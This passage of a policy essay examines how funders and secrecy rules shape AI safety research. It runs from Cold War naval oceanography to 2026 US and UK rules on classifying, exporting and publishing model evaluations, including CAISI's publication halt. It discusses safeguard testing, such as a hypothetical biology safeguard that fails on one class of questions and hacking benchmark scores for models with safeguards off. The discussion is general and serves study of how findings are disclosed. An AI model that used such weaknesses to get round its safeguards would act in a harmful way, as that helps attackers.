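Briscoe also complains that she cannot name a single research result that naval money corrupted. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks military-funded results are false, but her main claim is about questions that scientists did not ask. To that, he replies that no funder can pay for everything, so ONR chose broad areas such as physical oceanography, which is close to her own explanation of how the gaps arose. One funder's choices do little damage if scientists can take rejected ideas to another funder, but for years American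 oceanographers often could not do that.

Oreskes and Briscoe even read the same letter differently. In 1959 Paul Fye, the director of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, wrote to the NSF that Navy support had been generous and, in physical oceanography, free of restrictions on specific research. But he said it was too small to let his scientists plan their own voyages, so they relied on projects with military applications. This, he wrote, had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research itself". Oreskes ends her book with the letter. Briscoe objects that Fye was asking the NSF for money and had every reason to complain about the Navy.

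Oreskes also describes how secrecy slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics. The Navy classified much of its data on the sea floor, so scientists could not discuss it openly. Some mapmakers got around the rules by publishing deliberately coarse versions of their maps. Briscoe says that Oreskes confuses the effects of classification with the effects of funding, and the distinction is useful for access brokers. A broker could take money from a security agency and still publish everything. For such a broker, the oceanographers' blind spot would be a more relevant warning than the secrecy around their data.

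Scientists' own accounts are a poor guide to how military funding shaped their research. Oreskes found that oceanographers who had worked on naval problems later described their research as motivated purely by curiosity. Watkins and Ohnesorge, two philosophers of science, conclude that a dominant funder can change what scientists say about their motives as well as what they study. Similarly, a broker's staff may honestly say that no partner has influenced their agenda, but this is weak evidence that none has. A list of the projects they considered and rejected would be more useful.

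### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress tried to limit the research the military could fund. Senator Mike Mansfield won a clause, named after him, in the annual defence bill that President Nixon signed that November. The clause, section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), allowed the Defense Department to fund a research project only if it had a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

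The department told its officials to review every active project but gave them no common criteria. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and decided that 434 of them, or 7%, failed the test. Of these, 220 were using money from the 1970 budget, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the year's research funds.

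The 2% figure understates the loss somewhat, because most projects ran for years. The Air Force spent $3.9 million in 1970 on 72 of the projects it disqualified, but it had already spent nearly $19 million on them and would probably have kept supporting many. The table lists some of the projects the services dropped.

| Service | Project | Why it failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Preventing tooth decay (14 years, $256,000) | Most sailors did not serve long enough for the link to be direct |
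| Army | Mathematical theory (15 years, $343,000) | Not directly relevant to the Army's needs |
| Air Force | Violent protest and social movements in Western and Asian countries ($230,000) | More relevant to the State Department |
| Air Force | 26 projects in nuclear physics ($12 million) | More suitable for the AEC and the space agency, NASA |

Officials applied the same wording very differently. Army field offices disqualified 28 projects with 1970 funding, and headquarters reinstated half of them. In the Navy, the first reviewers rejected five of 200 projects in general physics, while the final reviewers rejected 47. The Air Force even dropped studies of collisions between birds and aircraft.

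ARPA interpreted the law more broadly and disqualified none of its projects. The auditors had doubts about several, including a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for the behavioural sciences. They thought this work was closer to the NSF's job.

The strict test lasted less than a year. In October 1970 the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced it with a much weaker one, under which a project needed only to have, in the Defense Secretary's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function. In the same law, Congress gave its opinion that a larger share of federal support for basic research should go through the NSF, but this did not move any money.

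Some work moved to civilian funders, though probably not much. The government asked Congress for a larger NSF budget for 1971, partly to continue good projects that the Defense Department and other agencies had dropped. According to Briscoe, more than $300 million of research could have moved from ONR to the NSF, but ONR kept the researchers because the NSF's budget did not grow enough to take them on. His figure seems too high for a single office, since the auditors put research funds for the whole Defense Department at $379 million. But he is probably right about why so little changed, because scientists could not leave a military funder until a civilian one had the money to take them.

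Briscoe also describes how ONR coped with the new rules. In the early 1970s, after he and his colleagues at Woods Hole had received their grants, they found an ONR document that explained the "military relevance" of their work in terms that appeared nowhere in their proposals. ONR's staff had made up the connection so they could keep funding what the scientists wanted to do.

This suggests that a sympathetic official can get around a relevance test with paperwork. The test may still have discouraged scientists from writing some proposals, which the auditors' figures on projects that officials stopped would not include.

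### Did defence research displace other research?

Government research can displace private research by hiring away the scientists and engineers that companies need, which economists call crowding out. It can also encourage private research, for example when a defence contract pays for a laboratory or produces a discovery that makes a company's next project worth funding.

It is hard to measure which effect is larger, because governments may fund industries that are already growing, where private research would have increased anyway, or industries in trouble. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) dealt with this by using changes in defence research spending. A country may increase its defence budget because of a war or a terrorist attack, which has little to do with the prospects of, say, its electronics companies. Many countries' defence research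 budgets rose steeply after 2001, for example. If private research then rises most in the industries that receive defence money, that money is a likely cause.

The journal version, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), combines data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with data on individual French companies. The economists predicted how much defence research each industry would receive and used changes in those predictions to isolate the effect of government money. They found that when government funding for research in an industry or company rose by 10%, private funding there rose by 5% to 6% on average, an effect called crowding in. ITIF reports a separate estimate for defence research alone, in which a 10% increase brought 4.3% more private research.

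The effect can be larger in dollars than it sounds, because companies often spend more on research than governments do. In an industry with $10 billion of defence research and $30 billion of private research, a 10% increase in defence research would add $1 billion, and the resulting 4.3% increase in private research would add about $1.3 billion. The economists also found that the extra private research raised productivity, and that government funding in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad.

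These results are good evidence that military research does not crowd out commercial research in the same industry. They are much weaker evidence about its effect on the choice of subjects, because the study measured how much companies spent, and spending could rise even if companies abandoned some questions entirely. American oceanography, for example, grew enormously with the Navy's money while the effects of sound on marine life went largely unstudied.

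Displacement is also more likely inside an access broker than in a whole industry. Companies can hire more engineers with more funding, but a tester with one week of access to a model cannot buy a second, so each added task takes time from another.

### From research money to model access

The history of ONR suggests looking for a security agency's influence on a broker in the choice of research fields. An agency that helps choose the fields doesn't need to dictate results or even forbid a subject, because researchers can have complete freedom within those fields and never notice what is missing. The cyberattack scenarios that AISI develops with the NCSC are one place to look for this influence.

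Model access differs from research money because researchers could often get money elsewhere. Oceanographers, for example, eventually found it easier to develop new instruments with ONR's money and then get the NSF to pay for long voyages on which to use them.

Having several patrons did not always help, because a dominant patron could block a project that others wanted to support. In April 1957 Stanford sent its proposal for a two-mile accelerator to the Defense Department, the AEC and the NSF. The physicists privately preferred ONR, which gave universities more freedom. But the AEC dominated particle physics by then, and neither Stanford nor ONR could proceed without its approval. When the White House's science advisers suggested that the agencies share the cost, the AEC refused and offered to pay for the accelerator alone, on its own conditions.

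Researchers who need a closed frontier model are in an even weaker position. A larger NSF budget could replace the Navy's money, but only OpenAI can supply GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off. Several brokers may have the same model and make different decisions about which researchers to admit. But they all depend on the developer, so a government that persuades the developer to delay access can stop every broker at once. This doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.

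The closest parallel in Oreskes's book is *Alvin*, a small submarine that could carry scientists to the deep sea floor. It was built with the Navy's needs in mind, and oceanographers could not use it for fundamental research until it had completed three years of naval missions. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed using *Alvin* to look for giant squid, but sea life was not a priority for the Navy. Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid in 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. After other agencies began to pay for dives, scientists in *Alvin* found hot springs on the ocean floor with communities of animals living around them.

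The Navy does not deserve all the blame for the delay. Most oceanographers showed no interest in *Alvin* at first, and Briscoe notes that its early work included engineering trials and a search for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain.

*Alvin* could make only one dive at a time, so a naval mission took the place of a scientific one. A model can serve thousands of people at once, so a security agency can use it without displacing other researchers, and any decision to keep them out needs a separate justification. But delay does more harm with a model. The hot springs were still there when the biologists arrived, whereas a researcher who waits three years for access to a frontier model will probably be studying one that hardly anyone still uses.

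## How secrecy rules reach AI safety findings

A finding about an AI model can be classified, as the Navy's sea-floor data was, but it can also stay secret because an export rule covers it or because the researcher promised the developer not to publish it. Some of these restrictions involve no security agency. Most depend on how the researcher got access to the model and who paid for the work, so researchers with better access usually have less freedom to publish.

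### What American officials can classify

American officials classify information under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which has three levels. "Confidential" is for information whose release could damage national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe the damage.

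The President, the Vice President, the heads of certain agencies and officials they authorize in writing can classify new information. The information must belong to the government, be under its control or be produced by or for it, and it must concern one of eight subjects. Three of these subjects could cover a test of an AI model: scientific matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.

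The ownership condition protects independent researchers. If a university team tests a public model with its own money, the government neither owns nor controls the result, so officials cannot classify it under the order. The order does let them classify results from the government's own testers or contractors.

Few testers can classify new information themselves, but many may have to apply someone else's classification decision. An agency can list subjects in a classification guide, and people who write about those subjects then mark their documents to match. A War Department guide could therefore determine, before a test begins, how a civilian tester marks the report. The classified tests of hacking ability that a White House order set up in June 2026 will probably work this way. Government staff, contractors or grantees who lack the power to classify may also produce something they think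 should be secret. They must then protect it and send it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

The order also bars officials from classifying information when they significantly doubt the need, or to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. Nor may they classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." The research rule strongly protects a study of bias in hospital software, but only weakly protects a study of whether a model helps people grow a pathogen, because that study is obviously linked to national security.

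Officials can classify a collection of individually harmless facts if the facts together reveal something new. A list of 500 biology questions, each answerable from a textbook, could be classified because it shows where a model's safeguards are weak. If officials cannot set an earlier end date, classification lasts ten years by default, and they can extend it to 25 years, by which time a finding about a frontier model will be mostly of historical interest.

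### Who can appeal a classification

Anyone with authorised access to classified information can challenge its status. The agency must offer an impartial review and protect the challenger from retribution. The challenger can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence's office and the National Security Advisor's staff.

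Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document and can appeal to the same panel. But they must describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which an outside researcher can hardly do for the results of a test they have never heard of. An agency may also refuse to confirm that a document exists if its existence is classified.

The panel is also slow. *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, reports more than 1,200 waiting appeals. More than half are before the panel because an agency missed a deadline. In August 2026, ISOO introduced procedures for settling similar appeals together and sending undecided cases back to agencies. Only the President can overturn the panel's decisions.

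A member of the public can also sue for a document under the US Freedom of Information Act. The Act's first exemption lets an agency withhold information only if it is "in fact properly classified", according to *Exemption 1* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A judge can therefore check whether officials followed the classification rules, although judges usually defer to agencies about the damage disclosure would likely cause.

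An agency can also decline to publish an unclassified report. In June 2026, officials halted publication of CAISI's assessments without needing to classify them. To withhold such a report from someone who requests it, the agency needs an exemption other than classification, such as the one for confidential business information.

### Nuclear information

Nuclear information has stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing the special nuclear material they need, or using that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits this definition is presumed secret until a department official decides otherwise. People often call such information "born secret".

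The law also covers private researchers, but only the Energy Secretary or the Deputy Secretary can classify information produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly, though it can leave out the details.

Under these rules, if a private laboratory's test leads a model to describe a plausible bomb component, the description may be Restricted Data by definition, even though neither of the two officials has seen it. The laboratory would be wise to ask the department before publishing.

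People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on the accuracy of such information when it appears in public. If an academic wrongly claims that a model gave correct advice on building a nuclear bomb, the specialists best able to correct her may have to stay silent.

The department decides all challenges itself. The director of its Office of Classification rules first, and a more senior department official hears the appeal. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date. The department presumes that basic biology and medicine are unclassified, so these rules would rarely affect a finding about pathogens.

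### Patents and exports

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can stop inventors from disclosing the contents of their patent applications if it decides that disclosure would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its criteria for deciding this. A secrecy order also blocks the patent. According to the Federal Register (2025), an order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. The applicant can appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

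Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports that the government imposed 356 new secrecy orders on patent applications in fiscal year 2024, up from 125 the year before, and had 6,471 in force at the end of the year. None of the new orders was the type imposed on private inventors. Most safety findings are not subject to these orders because researchers seldom patent a way around a safeguard. A company that applies to patent a better safeguard is more likely to face one.

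Export controls can require a licence to send controlled technical data abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what its export rules cover, and people can appeal its decisions within the department.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), these rules generally do not cover unclassified information that is available to the public without restriction. The exemption includes drafts sent to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers if the sender intends to publish. A researcher can therefore publish a controlled finding without a licence but may need one to send it privately to colleagues abroad. This gives her a reason to publish or say nothing, even when a private warning might be safest.

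### The Official Secrets Act

Britain's main secrecy law, the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, makes some disclosures a crime even if the document isn't marked secret. The strictest rule applies to members of the security and intelligence services, who commit an offence if they disclose any information relating to security or intelligence without authority, even if it does no harm. This includes any information the services hold, so a GCHQ employee could break the law by leaking a study of bias. A minister can give an outsider whose work is connected with the services a written notice that applies the same rule to them for five years and can be renewed.

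AISI's staff are civil servants. They and government contractors usually commit the offence only if the disclosure is damaging, such as one that harms the intelligence services' work or endangers British citizens abroad. But the Act separately covers information whose release would probably lead to a crime. This could include working instructions for defeating a biology safeguard, even if no intelligence agency had helped test it.

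When AISI runs tests with its American counterpart, an American decision to keep a result secret can also restrict what British researchers say about it. If the United States supplies information in confidence, that may be enough to show that releasing it would be damaging.

Civil servants can lawfully disclose protected information only as part of their official duties, so AISI's managers and ministers decide what its staff may publish. The Act provides no appeal if they refuse. Defendants can argue that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a disclosure would be damaging, but they have no public interest defence.

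The Attorney General decides whether to prosecute under the Official Secrets Act. *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, a House of Commons Library briefing, reports less than one prosecution a year. The Act probably keeps more findings secret by making staff cautious than through prosecutions.

### British freedom-of-information requests

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request information from a British public authority, including the Cabinet Office, which AISI is now part of. Section 23 exempts information that comes from or relates to certain security bodies, including GCHQ and MI5, and the authority does not have to consider whether the public would benefit from seeing it. Section 24 exempts other information when the exemption is necessary to protect national security, but the authority must weigh the public interest in releasing it.

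A minister can certify that either exemption applies. Someone whose request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, which can also review a minister's certificate.

AISI can refuse to release advice from the NCSC more easily than advice from Dstl, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which is listed in section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act, and Dstl is not listed. GCHQ itself is outside the Act, so if the government moved AISI into GCHQ, the public would lose the right to request any of AISI's records, including those about bias or jobs.

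### Developers' confidentiality terms

Even without these laws, a developer can keep a finding secret by making researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get access to a model. The agreement may cover the model's answers, its technical details or even the existence of the test. Researchers who sign usually need the developer's consent to publish anything the agreement covers. If they publish without it, the developer can sue them or refuse them access to its next model.

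A contract can also protect a company from embarrassment, but American officials are not allowed to classify information for that purpose. Terms vary even within one company. Anthropic's rules, for example, are looser for cyber jailbreaks than for biological ones.

A company that can veto a draft can suppress the whole paper. If it can only check the draft and remove its trade secrets within 30 days, it will probably leave the main result intact.

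### The American rule that favours openness

Under President Reagan's 1985 directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189, the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the information, and the funding agency must consider whether classification is needed before it awards the grant. An agency therefore should not fund open research and then use an informal restriction to suppress an awkward result.

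The directive makes an exception for restrictions in other laws, such as export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, written when the directive was new, warned that a careful reading of it and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for government control. But the directive has lasted. The Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008) explained to military officials how the directive applied to research contracts, and Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), updated in 2025, still uses the directive's definition.

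Suppose a university chemist with a federal grant signs a non-disclosure agreement to test a company's unreleased model. The directive may not protect her work, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It excludes proprietary research and industrial product development, and her testing resembles both.

Under the agreement, she can also lose the export rules' exemption for fundamental research. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its scientists that they lose it if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if they accept limits on team members' citizenship. She would then have to check whether the export rules control her results, though the results would not automatically become secret.

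Even if her results qualify, the model itself may not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* says the exemption does not cover controlled technology or software given to researchers for their work. The directive governs federal agencies, so it cannot release her from a promise to a company.

A careful contract can avoid some of these problems. Under the export rules, a sponsor may check a draft for confidential information it supplied and may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. Results under other agreed restrictions can still qualify once those restrictions end, so the chemist could ask for them to expire when the model is released. It is less clear whether a developer that lends a model but pays for nothing counts as a sponsor.

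### One finding at two brokers

Suppose an American broker tests an unreleased model's biology safeguard with 400 dangerous questions, 50 from each of eight classes. In seven classes, the safeguard blocks 343 of 350 questions, or 98%. In the eighth, requests for help with experiments that have gone wrong, it blocks only 20 of 50, or 40%. The overall rate is 91%, so a report with only this figure would not show the failure.

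The general result is that the safeguard fails badly on one class of biology questions. The test method covers how the team chose the questions, how many times it tried each one, and how it graded the answers. The operational detail includes the name of the class, the wording that got past the safeguard, and the model's answers.

The table compares two brokers. One is an open civilian broker whose agreement lets the developer remove only its own trade secrets. The other is run by the War Department, whose classification guide is assumed to cover weaknesses in safeguards against biological weapons.

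| Part of the finding | Open civilian broker | Security-run broker |
|---|---|---|
| General result | Public once the developer has had time to fix the safeguard | Probably secret at first, with a short public summary possible later |
| Test method | Mostly public, with harmless sample questions | Secret if it reveals intelligence about attackers; otherwise release is optional |
| Operational detail | Only the developer and a few vetted researchers | Only the developer's cleared staff and officials with a need to know |

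Both brokers would tell the developer first. The civilian broker could send the developer's engineers the failed questions the same day. The security-run broker might have to write an unclassified warning instead if the engineers who maintain the safeguard have no clearances. This could slow the repair, especially if the engineers need the exact wording of the questions to find the fault.

The civilian broker could then test the repaired safeguard and publish the general result and most of the method. Other researchers could write their own questions to look for the same weakness in other companies' models. Whether to name the class would be a harder decision, because naming it would help both those researchers and attackers. The broker could wait to name it until other developers had also checked their safeguards.

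This broker is still part of the government, so officials could classify its finding. But the executive order requires them to mark which parts of a document are classified and, if only a small part is, to put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. The broker's director could use this rule to argue for publishing everything except the operational detail.

The same rule applies to the security-run broker, so its staff could also write a public summary, but they would not have to publish it. They might argue that an attacker could use even the general result to choose which model to try. This is a good reason to delay publication while the safeguard is broken, but a much weaker one after the developer has fixed it.

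The civilian broker's advantage depends on its contract. If the contract let the developer veto publication, the developer could keep all three parts secret indefinitely, and the broker could not take the dispute to the classification appeals panel. The War Department's secrecy might then be preferable, since it would at least have an end date and a route of appeal.

If the developer releases the model without fixing the safeguard, an independent researcher could find the same weakness through a public account. American rules on classification, patents and exports would generally not stop her from publishing everything, including the wording that both brokers had withheld. The developer could close her account after she published, but anyone could already have copied the questions.

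## The United States in 2026: the NSA sets the threshold and public reports stop

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the NSA's director decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The NSA gained formal power over cyber testing, but most of the known interventions in CAISI came from the White House and the Commerce Department rather than from security agencies.

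### A new mission in 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that his department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" but also promised to keep commercial AI secure by "our national security standards". CAISI therefore had to make security its main subject without letting it become an excuse for regulation. It went on testing models, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recalls that it had seemed likely to give up safety work and promote AI instead.

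According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mission is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its mission also includes comparing American models with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The mission does not mention bias, which President Biden's 2024 memorandum had let the centre's predecessor test for "as appropriate". Much of this work would suit a security agency, but opposing foreign regulation is trade policy.

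### A director for four days and agreements with five companies

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The reason is uncertain. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote only that "many believe" the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer, was behind it. That hostility was partly about defence. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

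Chris Fall replaced Burns, and in May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, as well as other research. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

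Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports. This did not end the agreements. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. But outsiders lost an official account of the terms, which they needed to know what CAISI had promised the companies.

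The announcement said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but CAISI had published far fewer. A news list that NIST kept until June 2026 has four items about tests of particular models. Two were joint pre-deployment tests with AISI before CAISI was renamed, and two were evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The list may be incomplete, and some of the 40 evaluations may have covered the same model. But even if CAISI had published twice as many reports as the list shows, they would cover less than a fifth of its evaluations.

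Public reports on American models were therefore already scarce before the June halt. Both listed evaluations from after the renaming were of Chinese models, although they included American ones for comparison. Secrecy imposed by a security agency is only one possible explanation. CAISI can download DeepSeek's models and write about them without anyone's permission, while American developers give it access to unreleased models under agreements that may limit what it says. The mission Lutnick gave CAISI was also a reason to concentrate on China.

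### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The June order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section sets up the testing of frontier models:

1. The Treasury Secretary, the NSA's director and the director of the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. They had to consult White House officials and NIST's director.
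2. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the War Department.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government's access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, use and disclosure.
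5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who will get the model early. The aims are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The section does not authorise the government to require a licence, clearance or permit for a new model. A developer can refuse to take part and release its model anyway. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, an earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review.

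If a company plans to give a covered model to its partners on 31 October, the government can have it from 1 October. An independent safety researcher who is not a trusted partner must wait for the general release, which may come much later, and will usually get the version with all its safeguards. Researchers could in principle become trusted partners, but the order's stated aims favour companies that run or protect infrastructure. The order also calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber-security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

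The order never mentions CAISI. NIST's director has to be consulted about the design of the process but is not among those the NSA's director consults about the determination. CAISI, the civilian body with the most experience of testing frontier models, therefore has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

### Who decides what researchers see

Section 3 mentions researchers once, where it requires the agencies to develop their benchmark while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but it is not obvious which determination this means.

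In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) took the order's wording to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments, which would give one intelligence official control over what researchers see. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Under that reading, the order does not specify who controls what researchers see, so a researcher would not know whom to ask. Liu's reading fits the wording slightly better, because the same paragraph of the order has just directed the agencies to "determine the threshold".

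Either way, researchers have a weak claim to the assessments. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The assessments also come from a classified process, so a researcher without a clearance could receive only an unclassified version, and the phrase "as appropriate" does not oblige anyone to write one.

### The NSA as both standard-setter and judge

Liu mainly objects that this double role leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch mistakes. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had helped the models in its Zero Energy test, so readers could allow for it. If a classified benchmark had the same flaw and the NSA missed it, the agency might label a model dangerous partly because of that flaw.

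The NSA also wants these models for its own work. Designation determines which models the government asks to see early, so a lower threshold would bring it more models. An agency could set a low threshold out of caution and still benefit from it. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders could not tell whether the agency was being cautious or seeking access.

There are some checks on this. The director has to consult other officials, and developers can leave the voluntary scheme if the threshold seems unreasonable. The NSA is also better placed than most agencies to know what a serious attack requires. These are good arguments for letting it write the test, but weaker ones for letting it judge the results as well, particularly when another security-cleared body could do that without revealing anything to the public.

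### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, the Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

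The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The Journal's report is probably still accurate, because members of both parties wrote to the administration about the lack of publications, and NIST's news list includes no later assessment devoted to an American model.

The stated reason can explain only a short pause. The order's deadline was 1 August, and the White House completed the voluntary framework that month. But as of November, CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Officials may have needed more time to put the framework into practice, or they may have preferred not to publish. It may also be that nobody was responsible for telling CAISI it could resume.

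Gizmodo also reports that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. If that concern was the reason, it would be a more serious one than administrative convenience, but it would more easily justify removing dangerous details from reports than stopping all of them.

Budd supported the NSA's part in testing. He called its cyber-security expertise "world-class" and wanted it to work with CAISI, but he objected that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings. He argued that published findings help later researchers and the companies that build tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Four days later his office announced the letter under a firmer headline, *Budd Calls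 for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

Budd's request is almost as loose as the order's "as appropriate", because an official who wanted to publish nothing could say that no publication was possible. Still, Budd, a Republican who favours a large role for the NSA, saw no conflict between that role and public reports.

### Two reports on Chinese models

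CAISI published again on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, followed six days later. Budd's letter may have helped, since he had specifically praised this kind of report, but the timing alone does not prove it.

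The full GLM-5.2 report also gives results for American models, and the table shows two of its hacking tests. ExploitBench gives a model a vulnerable copy of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and the patch that fixes it. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the percentage of possible attack steps it achieves across 41 vulnerabilities. CTF-Archive measures the percentage of difficult security puzzles a model solves.

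| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For these tests, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used versions of the three American models with their system-level safeguards off but their trained refusals in place. The government therefore published how well these models could hack with some protections removed, about five weeks after the Journal reported the halt. Supporters of secrecy worry that evaluation reports help criminals decide which model to steal or pay for, and this table would help with that decision.

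Concern about attackers therefore does not explain the choice of reports very well. Officials could reasonably treat a table of scores differently from a full account of how to defeat one company's safeguards, because the table reveals less. But at least two other explanations fit the July reports equally well. The reports show American models ahead, which suits an administration that wants to promote them, and no confidentiality agreement covers the Chinese open-weight models.

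The GLM-5.2 report also shows what information outsiders lack about American models. Its 21 pages cover methods, error margins and warnings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI cautions that anyone running the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Another laboratory could use these details to plan its own tests and challenge CAISI's results.

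On 13 August Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026) cites reporting that the centre had dropped the subject from its latest assessments. The GLM-5.2 report supports this, with sections on general capabilities, hacking, the hijacking of AI agents and safeguards, but none on propaganda. "Malign foreign influence" is nevertheless part of the centre's mission. Security agencies usually care about foreign propaganda, and a published finding that a Chinese chatbot repeats it would not help anyone attack a network. A staff shortage or a political decision therefore seems a more likely explanation than pressure from those agencies, though neither is proven.

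### What the NSA and CAISSI did from August

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants access to every model. This goes well beyond the order, under which developers offer only covered models, and only for a limited time before release. According to ExecutiveGov, Kosiba named no companies and did not say whether the pre-release arrangement was running or whether anyone had used it.

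Earlier that month the White House had told leading developers that the programme would exclude models released with open weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, could hack about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If open-weight models stay about four months behind closed ones, some will soon reach whatever level the NSA considers dangerous without being covered by the programme, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. The exclusion is less of a problem for independent researchers, who can study these models closely without asking a developer or a broker.

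In the autumn CAISI became CAISSI, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence". Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one gives little indication of the centre's work.

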